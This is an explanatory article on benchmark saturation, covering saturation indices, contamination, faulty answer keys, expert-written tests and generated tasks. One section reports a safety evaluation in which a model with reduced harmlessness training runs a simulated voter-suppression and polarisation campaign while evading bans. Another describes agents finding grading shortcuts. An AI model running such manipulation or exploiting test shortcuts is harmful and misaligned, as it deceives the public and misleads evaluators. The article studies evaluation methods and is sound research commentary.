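# Benchmark saturation and tasks with adjustable difficulty in AI evaluation

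## What saturation is and how fixed test sets reach it

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Each question or task is called an item. An item might be a competition mathematics problem with a numerical answer, or a faulty piece of software with checks that a repair has to pass. Most benchmarks are fixed test sets, meaning their authors write the items once and every model attempts the same ones. The score is usually the share of items a model gets right, so a model that solves 460 of 500 problems scores 92%.

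Developers report such scores when they release a model, and buyers, researchers and regulators use them to judge which model is better and how fast the field is moving. A benchmark therefore needs discriminating power, the ability to show a real difference between two models above measurement noise. The noise comes mainly from sampling. The 500 problems are only some of those the benchmark could have included, and a different set would have given the same model a slightly different score. For a score s on n items, the typical size of that error (the standard error) is the square root of s(1 − s)/n. At 92% on 500 items it is about 1.2 percentage points, so two models that score 92% and 91% could easily swap places on another 500 problems.

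A test's power to distinguish models also depends on where their scores lie. Every fixed test set has a floor, the range of scores where nearly every model fails, and a ceiling, where nearly every model succeeds. In both ranges, a real difference in ability hardly changes the score. Halving the error rate from 40% to 20% raises a model's score by twenty points, but halving it from 2% to 1% raises it by only one.

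A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the maximum attainable and the benchmark can no longer tell them apart. This definition follows *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026), an International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) study of 60 language-model benchmarks. The paper separates saturation from stagnation, in which the best models score alike but far below that maximum. Scores on a stagnant benchmark still have room to rise, so it may tell the best models apart again when a new kind of model arrives. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give ARC-AGI v1, a set of abstract grid puzzles, as an example in their slides for the paper. It is often hard to tell whether a benchmark is saturated or stagnant, because nobody knows exactly what the maximum attainable score is.

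This definition does not depend on human-level performance. Models can all outscore people and still differ measurably from one another, and many benchmarks have no sound human baseline. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, instead used a score threshold, counting a benchmark as saturated once some model had reached 80% on it. By that rule, 27 of the 52 benchmarks they collected from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had saturated. Of the remaining 25, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024. The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures how much of the test remains unsolved, not how well the test distinguishes between models. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, would fall just short of the threshold with a top score of about 79%, yet the five best models in the ICML study's data are within 1.1 points of each other on it.

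### What a saturated safety test no longer shows

When a valid test of an ordinary skill saturates, it may simply mean that models have mastered the task. Saturation is more of a problem for safety tests. A developer who tests whether a model could run a cyberattack usually hopes to show that it could not, or that its ability falls short of some danger threshold. That argument needs an upper bound on ability, but a score near the test's maximum gives only a lower bound, because it shows that the model can do at least what the test demanded. Of two models with such scores, one may be far more dangerous than the other. A conclusion that the risk is low then has to rest on other evidence.

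Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of that model, contains an example of this. One evaluation directs the model to run a deceptive influence campaign on simulated social media for several weeks, either to depress turnout for a candidate or to inflame divisions in a country. The model has to work around account bans and rate limits. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, which differ in the number of fake personas, the set of platforms and the length of the campaign, and reported the median score at the hardest level. A version of the model with reduced harmlessness training scored 29.5 out of 32 on the turnout scenario and 28.5 on the polarisation scenario.

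Those scores fall in the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that can run such operations end to end with less than 10% human oversight. Anthropic still classed the result as "inconclusive" for two reasons. The evaluation appeared saturated and no longer clearly separated levels of ability near the threshold, and the campaign's targets were users simulated by Claude, so success with them might not carry over to people.

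By the strict definition, the test could still discriminate between some models, since Claude Mythos 5, the previous model in the series, had scored only 24.0 and 23.5. But it could not measure differences finely enough in the range of performance where the decision had to be made. It was already set to the hardest of its three levels, so the difficulty could not be raised. A harder version would have fixed this, but not the problem of the simulated audience.

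Outside evaluators have had the same problem. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The results did not provide one, and METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to bound the model by testing alone. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on some weaknesses it had noticed, such as misread instructions in difficult tasks, on the trend across earlier models, and on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

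In its next assessment, of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied more on the developer's own information. It primarily used background trends and information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It supplemented these with a few tests of its own. In November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on one AI research task and another questionnaire and interview. Such evidence may be good, but an outsider cannot check it by rerunning a test.

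Saturation can also hide a real difference between models. The research group Epoch AI examined why some observers thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview were about equally capable in cybersecurity. Some had used results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Scores on many of the benchmarks were also near the maximum, so those benchmarks could not easily have shown that the later version was much better at developing exploits. Newer benchmarks, where scores were further from the maximum, did show this. The news site The Decoder reported a related problem at the UK's AI Security Institute, which estimates the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 saturated the institute's test suite, and the estimates for both are very uncertain.

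Akhtar and Reuel warn that a list of benchmarks written into policy may become outdated faster than officials can revise it. They consider a saturated benchmark with known flaws the worst case, because its high scores create false confidence that a question about capability has been settled.

### An index of saturation

To compare benchmarks with one another, Akhtar and colleagues turned the idea into a number between 0 and 1. The calculation starts from the scores of the five best models on a benchmark's leaderboard. Call the best score s₁, the fifth-best s₅ and the number of items n. The ordinary standard error would divide by n, but the study divides by a smaller "effective" number of items, the square root of n:

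n_eff = √n

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff )

The error of the difference between the best and fifth-best scores combines the two:

SE_Δ = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff )

Dividing the spread of the top five by this error gives a ratio of signal to noise, and the index follows from the ratio:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

S = exp(−R²)

When the five models score identically, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the spread grows relative to the noise, the index falls quickly toward 0. The study sorts the results into bins: very low (under 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high.

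Suppose the best model scores 92% on a benchmark of 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 89%. The effective number of items is √1,000, or about 31.6. The two terms s(1 − s) are 0.0736 and 0.0979, which add up to 0.1715. Dividing by 31.6 and taking the square root gives an error of 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points. The 3-point spread is 0.41 times the error, and the index is exp(−0.166), or about 0.85, which puts the benchmark in the "high" bin.

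When the formula uses all 1,000 items, the error shrinks to 1.3 points, R rises to 2.29 and the index drops to about 0.005, so the same scores on the same test now count as very low saturation. Leaving the number of items out of the formula gives yet another result.

| Effective number of items | Error of the difference | R | Index | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (size plays no part) | 41.4 points | 0.07 | 0.99 | very high |
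| √1,000 ≈ 31.6 (the study's choice) | 7.4 points | 0.41 | 0.85 | high |
| 1,000 (ordinary standard error) | 1.3 points | 2.29 | 0.005 | very low |

The study uses the square root of n instead of n because its benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest would show almost no noise and therefore almost no saturation. Leaderboard scores also often come from different evaluation set-ups, and noise from that source does not shrink as a test grows, so the ordinary standard error is probably too small. But the square root is a convention, and it makes a generous allowance for noise. An index of 0.7, where the "high" bin begins, corresponds to an R of about 0.6, which on 1,000 items equals 3.4 ordinary standard errors. A benchmark can thus count as highly saturated even though a conventional significance test would easily separate its best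 model from its fifth-best.

The index also differs from the definition in a second way. Saturation requires scores near the highest attainable, but the formula has no term for that. The study uses the best observed score as its estimate of the highest attainable, which places the best model at the top whatever its score. If the three-point spread in the example were between 33% and 30%, the index would rise to 0.94, because s(1 − s), and with it the estimated noise, is larger toward the middle of the scale. Five models that fail two thirds of the items would then look more saturated than five that fail a tenth. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing LiveBench, which has an index of 0.99 at scores of about 79%, a case they describe as stagnation. Any count of saturated benchmarks based on the index alone will therefore include stagnant ones.

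Both problems show up in the study's own cases. The last column below repeats the calculation with the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Spread of top five (points) | R | Index | Index with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, updated regularly) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
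| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |

All four benchmarks change bins. MATH-500 is the clearest case of saturation by any definition, with the top five models scoring between 98.2% and 99.2%. On 500 items, the fifth-best model made nine errors and the best made four, a difference too small to show whether it was luck. TruthfulQA is harder to classify because the study describes its spread as larger than the uncertainty, but an R of 0.78 means that the spread is smaller than one standard error as the study calculates it.

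### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues began with 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with public documentation, clear scoring and a usable leaderboard, and required those from the developers' reports to appear in at least five. They then added some benchmarks to fill gaps, such as in multilingual testing. Twenty-three researchers annotated the final 60 benchmarks, and the analysis covers 14 properties that might be related to saturation. The study's six hypotheses were that benchmarks saturate faster if they have public test data, are only in English, contain machine-made items, use multiple-choice or other closed answers, are older and more popular, or build items from templates.

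Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The study's headline figure of "nearly half" depends on the index using the square root of test set size, √n. Replacing √n with n kept only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) in the same bin, and leaving size out kept 23.3%. Most moved to a neighbouring bin, and the order of the benchmarks changed little, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.88. The study is therefore better evidence of how saturated benchmarks are relative to each other than of how many are saturated.

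Age and test-set size were the most consistent predictors in a joint statistical model that included most of the annotated properties. The age effect is plausible but modest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, against 54.5% of those older than five years, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. On its own, this trend is not statistically significant. The selection of benchmarks may have weakened it, since those that saturated within months and then dropped out of use would have been less likely to qualify for the study. Deveci and Ataman observed that developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models score highly on it.

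The effect of size is more suspect because size is part of the index. For a given pair of scores, R grows with the fourth root of n. Top scores of 92% and 89% give an index of 0.95 on 100 items and 0.19 on 100,000. A regression of the index on test-set size will therefore partly reflect the formula, regardless of how large tests behave in practice. The joint model accounts for about 88% of the variation, partly because of the same circularity, and a model with that many predictors and only 60 cases tends to fit closely anyway. More items do make small differences statistically easier to detect, but the study adds little independent evidence of this.

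Several supposed safeguards showed no reliable effect. Benchmarks with private test data were about as saturated as public ones, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to support Akhtar and Reuel's claim that their work disproves the protective value of private data. If two of the four had been highly saturated, the true rate among private benchmarks could have been anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The 31 benchmarks that ask for open-ended answers also showed no meaningful difference in saturation from the 28 closed ones. This comparison is better balanced, and the two groups are similar in age.

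Templates matter more for what follows because programs that generate tasks usually work from them. The study compared 14 templated benchmarks with 46 others and found no significant difference (p = 0.10), but with groups of that size it could have missed a moderate effect. The result also has little bearing on generators with adjustable difficulty, since a template may not include any way to make its items harder.

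After controlling for age, neither a benchmark's popularity nor whether it was multilingual was significantly related to saturation. Multilingual benchmarks had looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also newer, with an average age of 32.9 months against 48.9. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, and some, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult reasoning tasks, had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. However, benchmark age differs sharply between curation methods, and experts may simply write harder items. Fully machine-made benchmarks also had low saturation, but they were too recent to support a conclusion.

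### Why scores converge

A high index shows that the best scores are close together, but not why. Deveci and Ataman consider it generally unknown whether improved ability or contamination drives saturation. The ICML study is observational and does not identify the mechanism either. Several causes can affect the same benchmark at once.

Models may have really improved at the task. Some of the best evidence comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, in which Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed scores from about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of training computation, and checked whether later models surpassed that boundary. The boundary barely moved on four of the six benchmarks, but it kept rising on the hardest level of the MATH problem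 set. In a related analysis by model size, they estimated that the score within reach of a 13-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, rose from 3% to 94% on those problems between the earliest and latest dates in the data. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on factual knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%.

Bigger models cannot explain gains that large at a fixed size. The obvious explanation is better training, since methods for training models in mathematics have improved a great deal. But training on large numbers of competition problems improves both a model's mathematics and its fit to the test, and the rising boundary does not separate the two effects.

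A test is contaminated when its items, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer without working it out. Public test sets spread across the web, where much training data comes from. Akhtar and colleagues cite Balloccu and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. They also cite Deng and colleagues (2024), who removed parts of real test questions and found that GPT-4 and Claude could fill them in with suspicious accuracy. In the extreme case, when a developer trains a model directly on the test set, the score becomes nearly perfect and no longer measures ability.

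How much contamination inflates the scores of leading models is another matter. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students that took place in February 2025. Models released before that date could not have trained on its problems; later ones could. MATH-500 is older than all the models in the comparison, so it served as a yardstick. The researchers fitted the equation

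logit(AIME score) = α + β · logit(MATH-500 score) + γ · (1 if the model came out after AIME 2025, otherwise 0)

in which the logit is a transformation that stretches out scores near 0% and 100%. A clearly positive γ would mean that later models did better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predicted, as one would expect if they had seen the problems. Across 90 models γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

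That result is evidence against heavy leakage of one particular competition, but the authors do not rule out a modest effect. The comparison also relies on MATH-500, which the ICML study lists as having a contamination problem. If later models had memorised more of both tests, γ could stay small while both scores were too high.

A model can also fit a benchmark closely without having seen any of its items. Developers who measure every new version against the same test keep the changes that raise the score, and some of those changes suit the test's format more than the skill it is meant to measure. For example, Akhtar and colleagues cite research in which models could pick the right option in multiple-choice tests without reading the question. They suspect that repeated optimisation against a fixed test makes older benchmarks more saturated. This would also explain why keeping test data private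 might not prevent saturation, because developers can learn the style and subject matter of hidden questions from published examples. The hypothesis is reasonable but has little direct support, since the data include only four private benchmarks and show a weak trend with age.

Errors in the answer key lower the highest attainable score. If 5% of the items in a test have wrong answers on record, a model that solves every problem correctly will score about 95%. The best models will cluster near that score, which looks like stalled progress even though they have solved all the problems. A score clearly above 95% is a warning sign, because a model is unlikely to match the wrong answers unless it has seen them or makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote them.

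According to the ICML study, OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark in which models repair real software, and reported that the automatic checks for many frequently failed items rejected working repairs. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 40 had documented quality problems, and these were more saturated than the rest. They were also older, with an average age of 51.5 months compared with 30.9, so people had had more time to find their faults.

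Finally, a test may have too few items to detect real differences between models. Based on the standard error, distinguishing a score of 92% from 89% at 95% confidence takes about 730 items, and distinguishing 92% from 91% takes about 6,000. On a 30-item test, a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. Some of this apparent saturation comes from the method of comparison. The calculation above treats the two models' scores as independent, even though both models answered the same questions and probably missed many of the same hard ones. Comparing their answers item by item removes much of this shared variation and can reveal smaller differences without adding questions, but readers cannot do this if a leaderboard publishes only total scores.

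## The case for better fixed test sets

Most of these problems have remedies that keep the test set fixed. Authors can correct a faulty answer key, add items, keep items private or write harder ones. People who favour these repairs want to keep the advantages of a fixed set, above all that every model is tested on the same items.

Adamczewski and Bloom make this argument for mathematics in *FrontierMath Erdős*. In 2026 AI systems disproved the unit distance conjecture and found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, both well-known open problems. Drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, Adamczewski and Bloom point out that nobody can work out a success rate from such announcements. Failed attempts go unreported, costs and human help are often unclear, and different models rarely try the same problems. Their benchmark therefore gives every model the same 68 unsolved problems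 from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model has a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance, and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They concede that the benchmark does not settle how much of a solution already existed in the literature.

People can take a fixed test too, so a model's score can be compared with theirs. Epoch AI placed problems from three mathematics competitions on a ten-point difficulty scale, using ratings by a training company and the coach of the US olympiad team. In 2025 several models scored above 95% on problems rated up to 5, while no model had solved any of the three problems rated 9. Those results are now old, but a teacher who knows the competitions can immediately tell from them what level of problem the models could solve.

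Experts can also write questions that a program would struggle to produce. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Other fixed tests ask which caption for a cartoon is funniest, or whether a reply on the forum Reddit is sarcastic. A program that generated such questions would also need a reliable way to determine the right answers. Finally, a solved set is a public record of an achievement, because anyone with access to the problems can see what the model solved.

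### Harder questions from experts

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions, most with short answers that a grader can check against a key. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The organisers tested leading models on each submitted question and kept it only if the models failed or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse than chance. Experts then reviewed the remaining questions in two rounds.

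*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 8% and presented the exam as the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. The version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes it as an expert-level benchmark instead. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, though the model used tools, which may account for part of the rise. The first scores were also low partly because the organisers had removed the questions that models of the time could answer.

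Filtering questions in this way also raises the share that have wrong answers on record. When the recorded answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. Suppose 5% of submissions have wrong answers on record and the models solve 70% of the rest. Of every 100 submissions, about 28.5 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones remain, so the share of faulty questions triples to about 15%, and the human reviewers then have to find them.

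In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong, and the exam's team confirmed part of this finding. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the questions. If 30% of those had wrong answers and all the other answers were correct, the highest attainable score would be about 95%.

In September 2026 the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the exam's questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, says in its published method, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, that half of them test reasoning and half test knowledge. It now lists the full exam as a legacy evaluation.

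Claude Fable 5.2 leads on HLE-Diamond with 80.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon with 71.3%. With 1,000 questions, the eight-point lead is about four times the standard error of the difference, so the refined exam can still separate the best model from the second, but not the second from the third.

Epoch AI worked with more than 60 mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems whose answers a program can check, released in November 2024. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位, recounts the benchmark's history. The original 300 problems had three tiers, from difficult undergraduate and olympiad questions to the exploratory research of an early doctoral student. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. Tao thought AI might not solve the hardest ones for several years.

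When reasoning models began to solve more of the problems in the first three tiers, Epoch AI added a fourth tier of 50 problems in 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them. Each spent a few weeks on a research project in their own field and condensed the result into one question with a checkable answer. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

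By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's fourth tier and solved the one problem there that no model had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also calls it saturated. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best score on FrontierMath as a whole at 94% by September. Todd had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

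The same history shows how hard it is to get expert questions right. OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected, so Epoch AI had two models search for suspicious problems and mathematicians check each one. As 量子位 reports, the revised version of June 2026 corrected 12 of the fourth tier's 50 problems and dropped another 7. Specialists had spent weeks on the set, yet more than a third of it had to be corrected or dropped. Because of these changes, the 5% score from 2025 and the 97.6% score from 2026 are not from exactly the same test.

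### Harder replacements for each task

Authors can also keep the structure of an old benchmark and make each part harder. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 reasoning tasks, such as sorting words, tracking objects that change hands and judging causes. Akhtar and colleagues listed it among the tests that had not saturated, but *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models scored above 90% on it. Many BIG-Bench Hard questions had only a few possible answers, so guessing worked well, and some had shortcuts. In a task about recognising shapes from drawing commands, for instance, three line commands always meant a triangle.

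BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaces each task with a harder one of a similar kind. For example, a model has to sort words by an alphabet with two letters swapped, or find the mistake in someone else's sorting, rather than just sort words alphabetically. The new questions are about six times as long on average. The researchers tested each task on two Gemini models, one specialised in reasoning, and revised it until both scored below 70%.

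Making a task longer did not always make it harder. In the original benchmark, models had to judge whether expressions such as "(not True) or False" are true. When the researchers added many more clauses, the reasoning model still did well because it wrote the expression as a line of Python code and evaluated it. The task became difficult only after the researchers replaced some of the symbols with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa".

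The first scores left plenty of room for improvement. The best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 44.8%, and the best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 9.8%. These figures are low partly because of the averaging method. Kazemi and colleagues used a harmonic mean, which penalises a model heavily for its worst tasks, and added 1 to each task score a to avoid dividing by zero:

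H = 23 / Σ 1/(a + 1)

DeepSeek R1 averaged about 35% across the 23 tasks but scored 0% on two of them, and its harmonic mean was 6.8%. If it had scored 10% on those two tasks, its harmonic mean would have been 14.9%. The two leaders scored 54.2% and 23.9% by the ordinary average over all questions.

Results on the tasks that involve humour and judgement differed from those on the formal tasks. On counting objects, o3-mini scored 90% and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, scored 6.5%. But o3-mini scored lower than GPT-4o on choosing the best cartoon caption (16% against 23%) and on recognising sarcasm (24% against 38.5%). A benchmark made up only of formal puzzles would not have shown this difference, which supports including tasks with human content.

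It is unclear how much room for improvement BIG-Bench Extra Hard still leaves. The 44.8% score came from an early 2025 model and gives little idea of how current models would do. Artificial Analysis, which regularly compares models, does not include the benchmark in its current or legacy evaluations.

### A steady supply of new items

Replacing questions regularly deals with contamination more directly than making them harder does, because a model cannot have memorised a problem written after its training ended. LiveBench takes questions from recent material, including competitions, research papers and news articles, and updates the set over time. MathArena runs models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place.

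The cost of a fixed test set depends mostly on who writes the questions and who marks the answers. For MathArena, competition organisers have already written and checked the problems. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a program can mark them and the main expense is running the models. Olympiad problems require proofs, which expert graders take much longer to mark. Epoch AI notes that MathArena stopped grading solutions to the 2025 US olympiad in June of that year.

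Competitions also supply few problems at any one level of difficulty. When Epoch AI sorted the 2025 problems by difficulty, only four were rated 6 and two were rated 9. It had to add problems from a student-run competition and the previous year's international olympiad to draw further conclusions.

A series that commissions both its problems and its marking is far more expensive. First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research problems in October, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts met for two days to grade the results for correctness, writing and credit to earlier work. If all thirty attended both days, marking the 50 possible solutions took up to 60 expert-days, or 1.2 per solution. Running the systems cost from $36, for a direct test of GPT-6 Astra, to about $2,000.

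Comparisons within a round are fair because all the systems attempt the same problems, but comparisons between rounds are much weaker. ProofCouncil, a system built around GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems, two more than in the previous round, and OpenAI's model rose from five to seven. But even ignoring any change in difficulty, the standard error of the difference between seven and nine out of ten is about 17 percentage points, nearly as large as the 20-point gain. First Proof had also begun to deduct marks for wrong answers, which encourages systems to leave problems blank. The systems may well have improved, as the organisers conclude, but these scores alone are weak evidence of it.

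LiveBench has many more questions, so chance matters less, but replacing them creates the same problem. If this year's best model scores 79% and last year's scored 75%, the new questions may be easier. The organisers can run old models on the new set, as long as the developers still offer them, or keep some questions from one round to the next, which exposes those questions to contamination again. Statistical methods, covered in a later section, can link rounds that share models or questions.

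Adding new questions does not stop the best scores from converging either, as happened on LiveBench. LiveCodeBench also adds new problems over time, and Artificial Analysis now lists it among its legacy evaluations. If new questions are no harder than the old ones, better models will eventually solve nearly all of them without having seen any before.

### What a saturated set can still measure

The usual response to a saturated test is to replace it with a harder one. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, argue that this discards a test that is still useful. Their example is CORE-Bench Hard, which measures whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper. The agent receives the paper's code and data and a short description file. It has to install the right software, run the analysis and answer questions about the output.

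When Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues first tested agents on CORE-Bench, the best one solved 22.2% of the hardest tasks. Nicholas Carlini later ran Claude Opus 4.5 with a different scaffold, the software that manages a model's steps and tools. The score rose so much that, after three days of checks and some corrections to the grading, the maintainers announced that *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

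Nadgir and colleagues then read the agents' logs, with a language model's help, and found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. In 20 tasks they found shortcuts, such as an answer that an agent could copy from an existing file without running the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to run into these faults. The team removed or repaired the affected tasks and added ten others, for a new total of 39. The best agent solved all of them, and several others missed only one.

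Most agents also did well on 19 further tasks, mainly from engineering and physics, which the original benchmark did not cover. The five best agents were statistically indistinguishable on these tasks. These results are some evidence of a general skill, but with only 19 tasks, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 83%.

With accuracy no longer separating the leaders, the researchers compared other properties:

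| Property | What they found |
|---|---|
| Cost | GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less than GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting, with the same accuracy of 97.4% |
| Reliability | Over repeated runs, the more accurate agents were also more consistent |
| Confidence | Five agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and their confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones |
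| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning solved 94.9% of tasks with OpenAI's Codex software and 51.3% with CORE-Agent |

The scaffold has the most striking effect. Claude Opus 4.6 got its perfect score with CORE-Agent, the scaffold that did so badly with GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and another scaffold, but it solved 12 of the 39 tasks with only one of the two. It solved every task with at least one of the scaffolds tried. Part of the difference between models on a leaderboard may therefore come from their scaffolds.

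The researchers also tested whether an agent saves people time. Five of them attempted to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with GPT-5.4 and 25 without it. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the unaided sessions reached the three-hour limit and no assisted session did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did all the work once a person started it.

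This result is useful, though the participants were study authors and had no verified answers to check their work against. It required new papers and a new experiment, so it does not show that the old tasks were still useful. The findings on cost, reliability and scaffolds are better evidence of that, because they come from the benchmark itself.

A stricter scoring rule can also spread out the scores of the best models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 simple prompts in groups of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed four times out of four within a group, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

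Much of that drop comes from requiring four successes in a row. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time does this with probability 0.97⁴, or 88.5%. The stricter score still matters to anyone who needs a system to work every time, and it makes small differences easier to see. But it also magnifies noise, and it measures how reliable a model is on easy tasks, not how hard a task it can do.

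### Whether rapid saturation is a failure

The main objection to expert-written tests is that all this work buys little time.

| Test | Early best score | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (November 2026) | 22 months |
| FrontierMath | under 2% (November 2024) | 94% (September 2026) | 22 months |
| FrontierMath, fourth tier | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |

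The fourth tier was the hardest to write and lasted the shortest time. If each problem took three weeks, 50 problems took about 150 weeks, or roughly three years of work for one mathematician. Further rounds will be harder to staff, since each new problem must be too hard for the best models and have an answer that its author knows.

Defenders of such tests can reply that a valid test which saturates quickly has served its purpose by revealing rapid progress. This reply is convincing for FrontierMath. Models from more than one company did well on its fourth tier, including Claude Fable 5 with 90.2%. Around the same time, AI systems were also solving open problems outside any benchmark, which they could not have done by memorising test answers. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, made a similar point in a comment quoted by 量子位. He said earlier models had looked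 for numerical shortcuts, but GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

But the reply depends on the test being valid, and much of the checking for CORE-Bench and the fourth tier came only when models were already doing well. The reply also does not help anyone who has to compare the next two models or needs an upper bound on what a model can do.

A saturated set can be replaced with a harder one, but its designers have to guess how much harder to make it. On the Erdős problems of Adamczewski and Bloom, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 and the other four systems solved none. A model with the same 3% chance on each problem would solve none about one time in eight, so the result barely separates the five. GPT-6 Astra thus scores close to 100% on one fixed set in the FrontierMath series and close to zero on another. First Proof's problems are nearer the right difficulty for GPT-6 Astra, which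 solved seven out of ten, but each round has only ten problems.

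## The case for generating tasks with adjustable difficulty

Generating test items with a program removes much of the guesswork about difficulty. If every model solves a puzzle with 10 objects and none solves it with 50, the tester can try 20 or 30 and generate as many items of that size as the comparison needs. This kind of benchmark is called a parameterised benchmark. A setting that should make its items easier or harder, such as the number of objects, is called a difficulty parameter. The discrimination window is the range of settings in which the models neither all succeed nor all fail. As models improve, the window moves to harder settings, and the tester can follow it without commissioning new questions.

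### How a generator makes and marks a task

The designer first chooses a task family, a type of problem whose form stays the same while its contents vary. One example is 3SAT, a standard problem in computer science. The solver gets a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C" and has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is true.

The program then picks its settings, say 20 variables and 20 clauses, and builds a random instance. It also has to determine whether the instance has a solution. It can guarantee one by choosing a hidden value for each variable and writing only clauses that those values satisfy. Or it can write clauses without that restriction and run a solver, software that searches systematically for a solution or proves that there is none.

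A template turns the clauses into a prompt, with instructions on how to format the answer. A verifier (a program that checks answers) then extracts the proposed values from the model's reply and tests them against each clause. It accepts any values that satisfy all the clauses, not just the generator's own solution.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DyVal*, gave an early formal description of this procedure for language models. For a task T, they write the whole test as

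A_T = F(G(C))

Here C stands for the constraints, G for the algorithm that generates an instance within them, and F for the function that describes the instance in words. Some constraints keep the problem valid, for example by ruling out division by zero, and others control its complexity.

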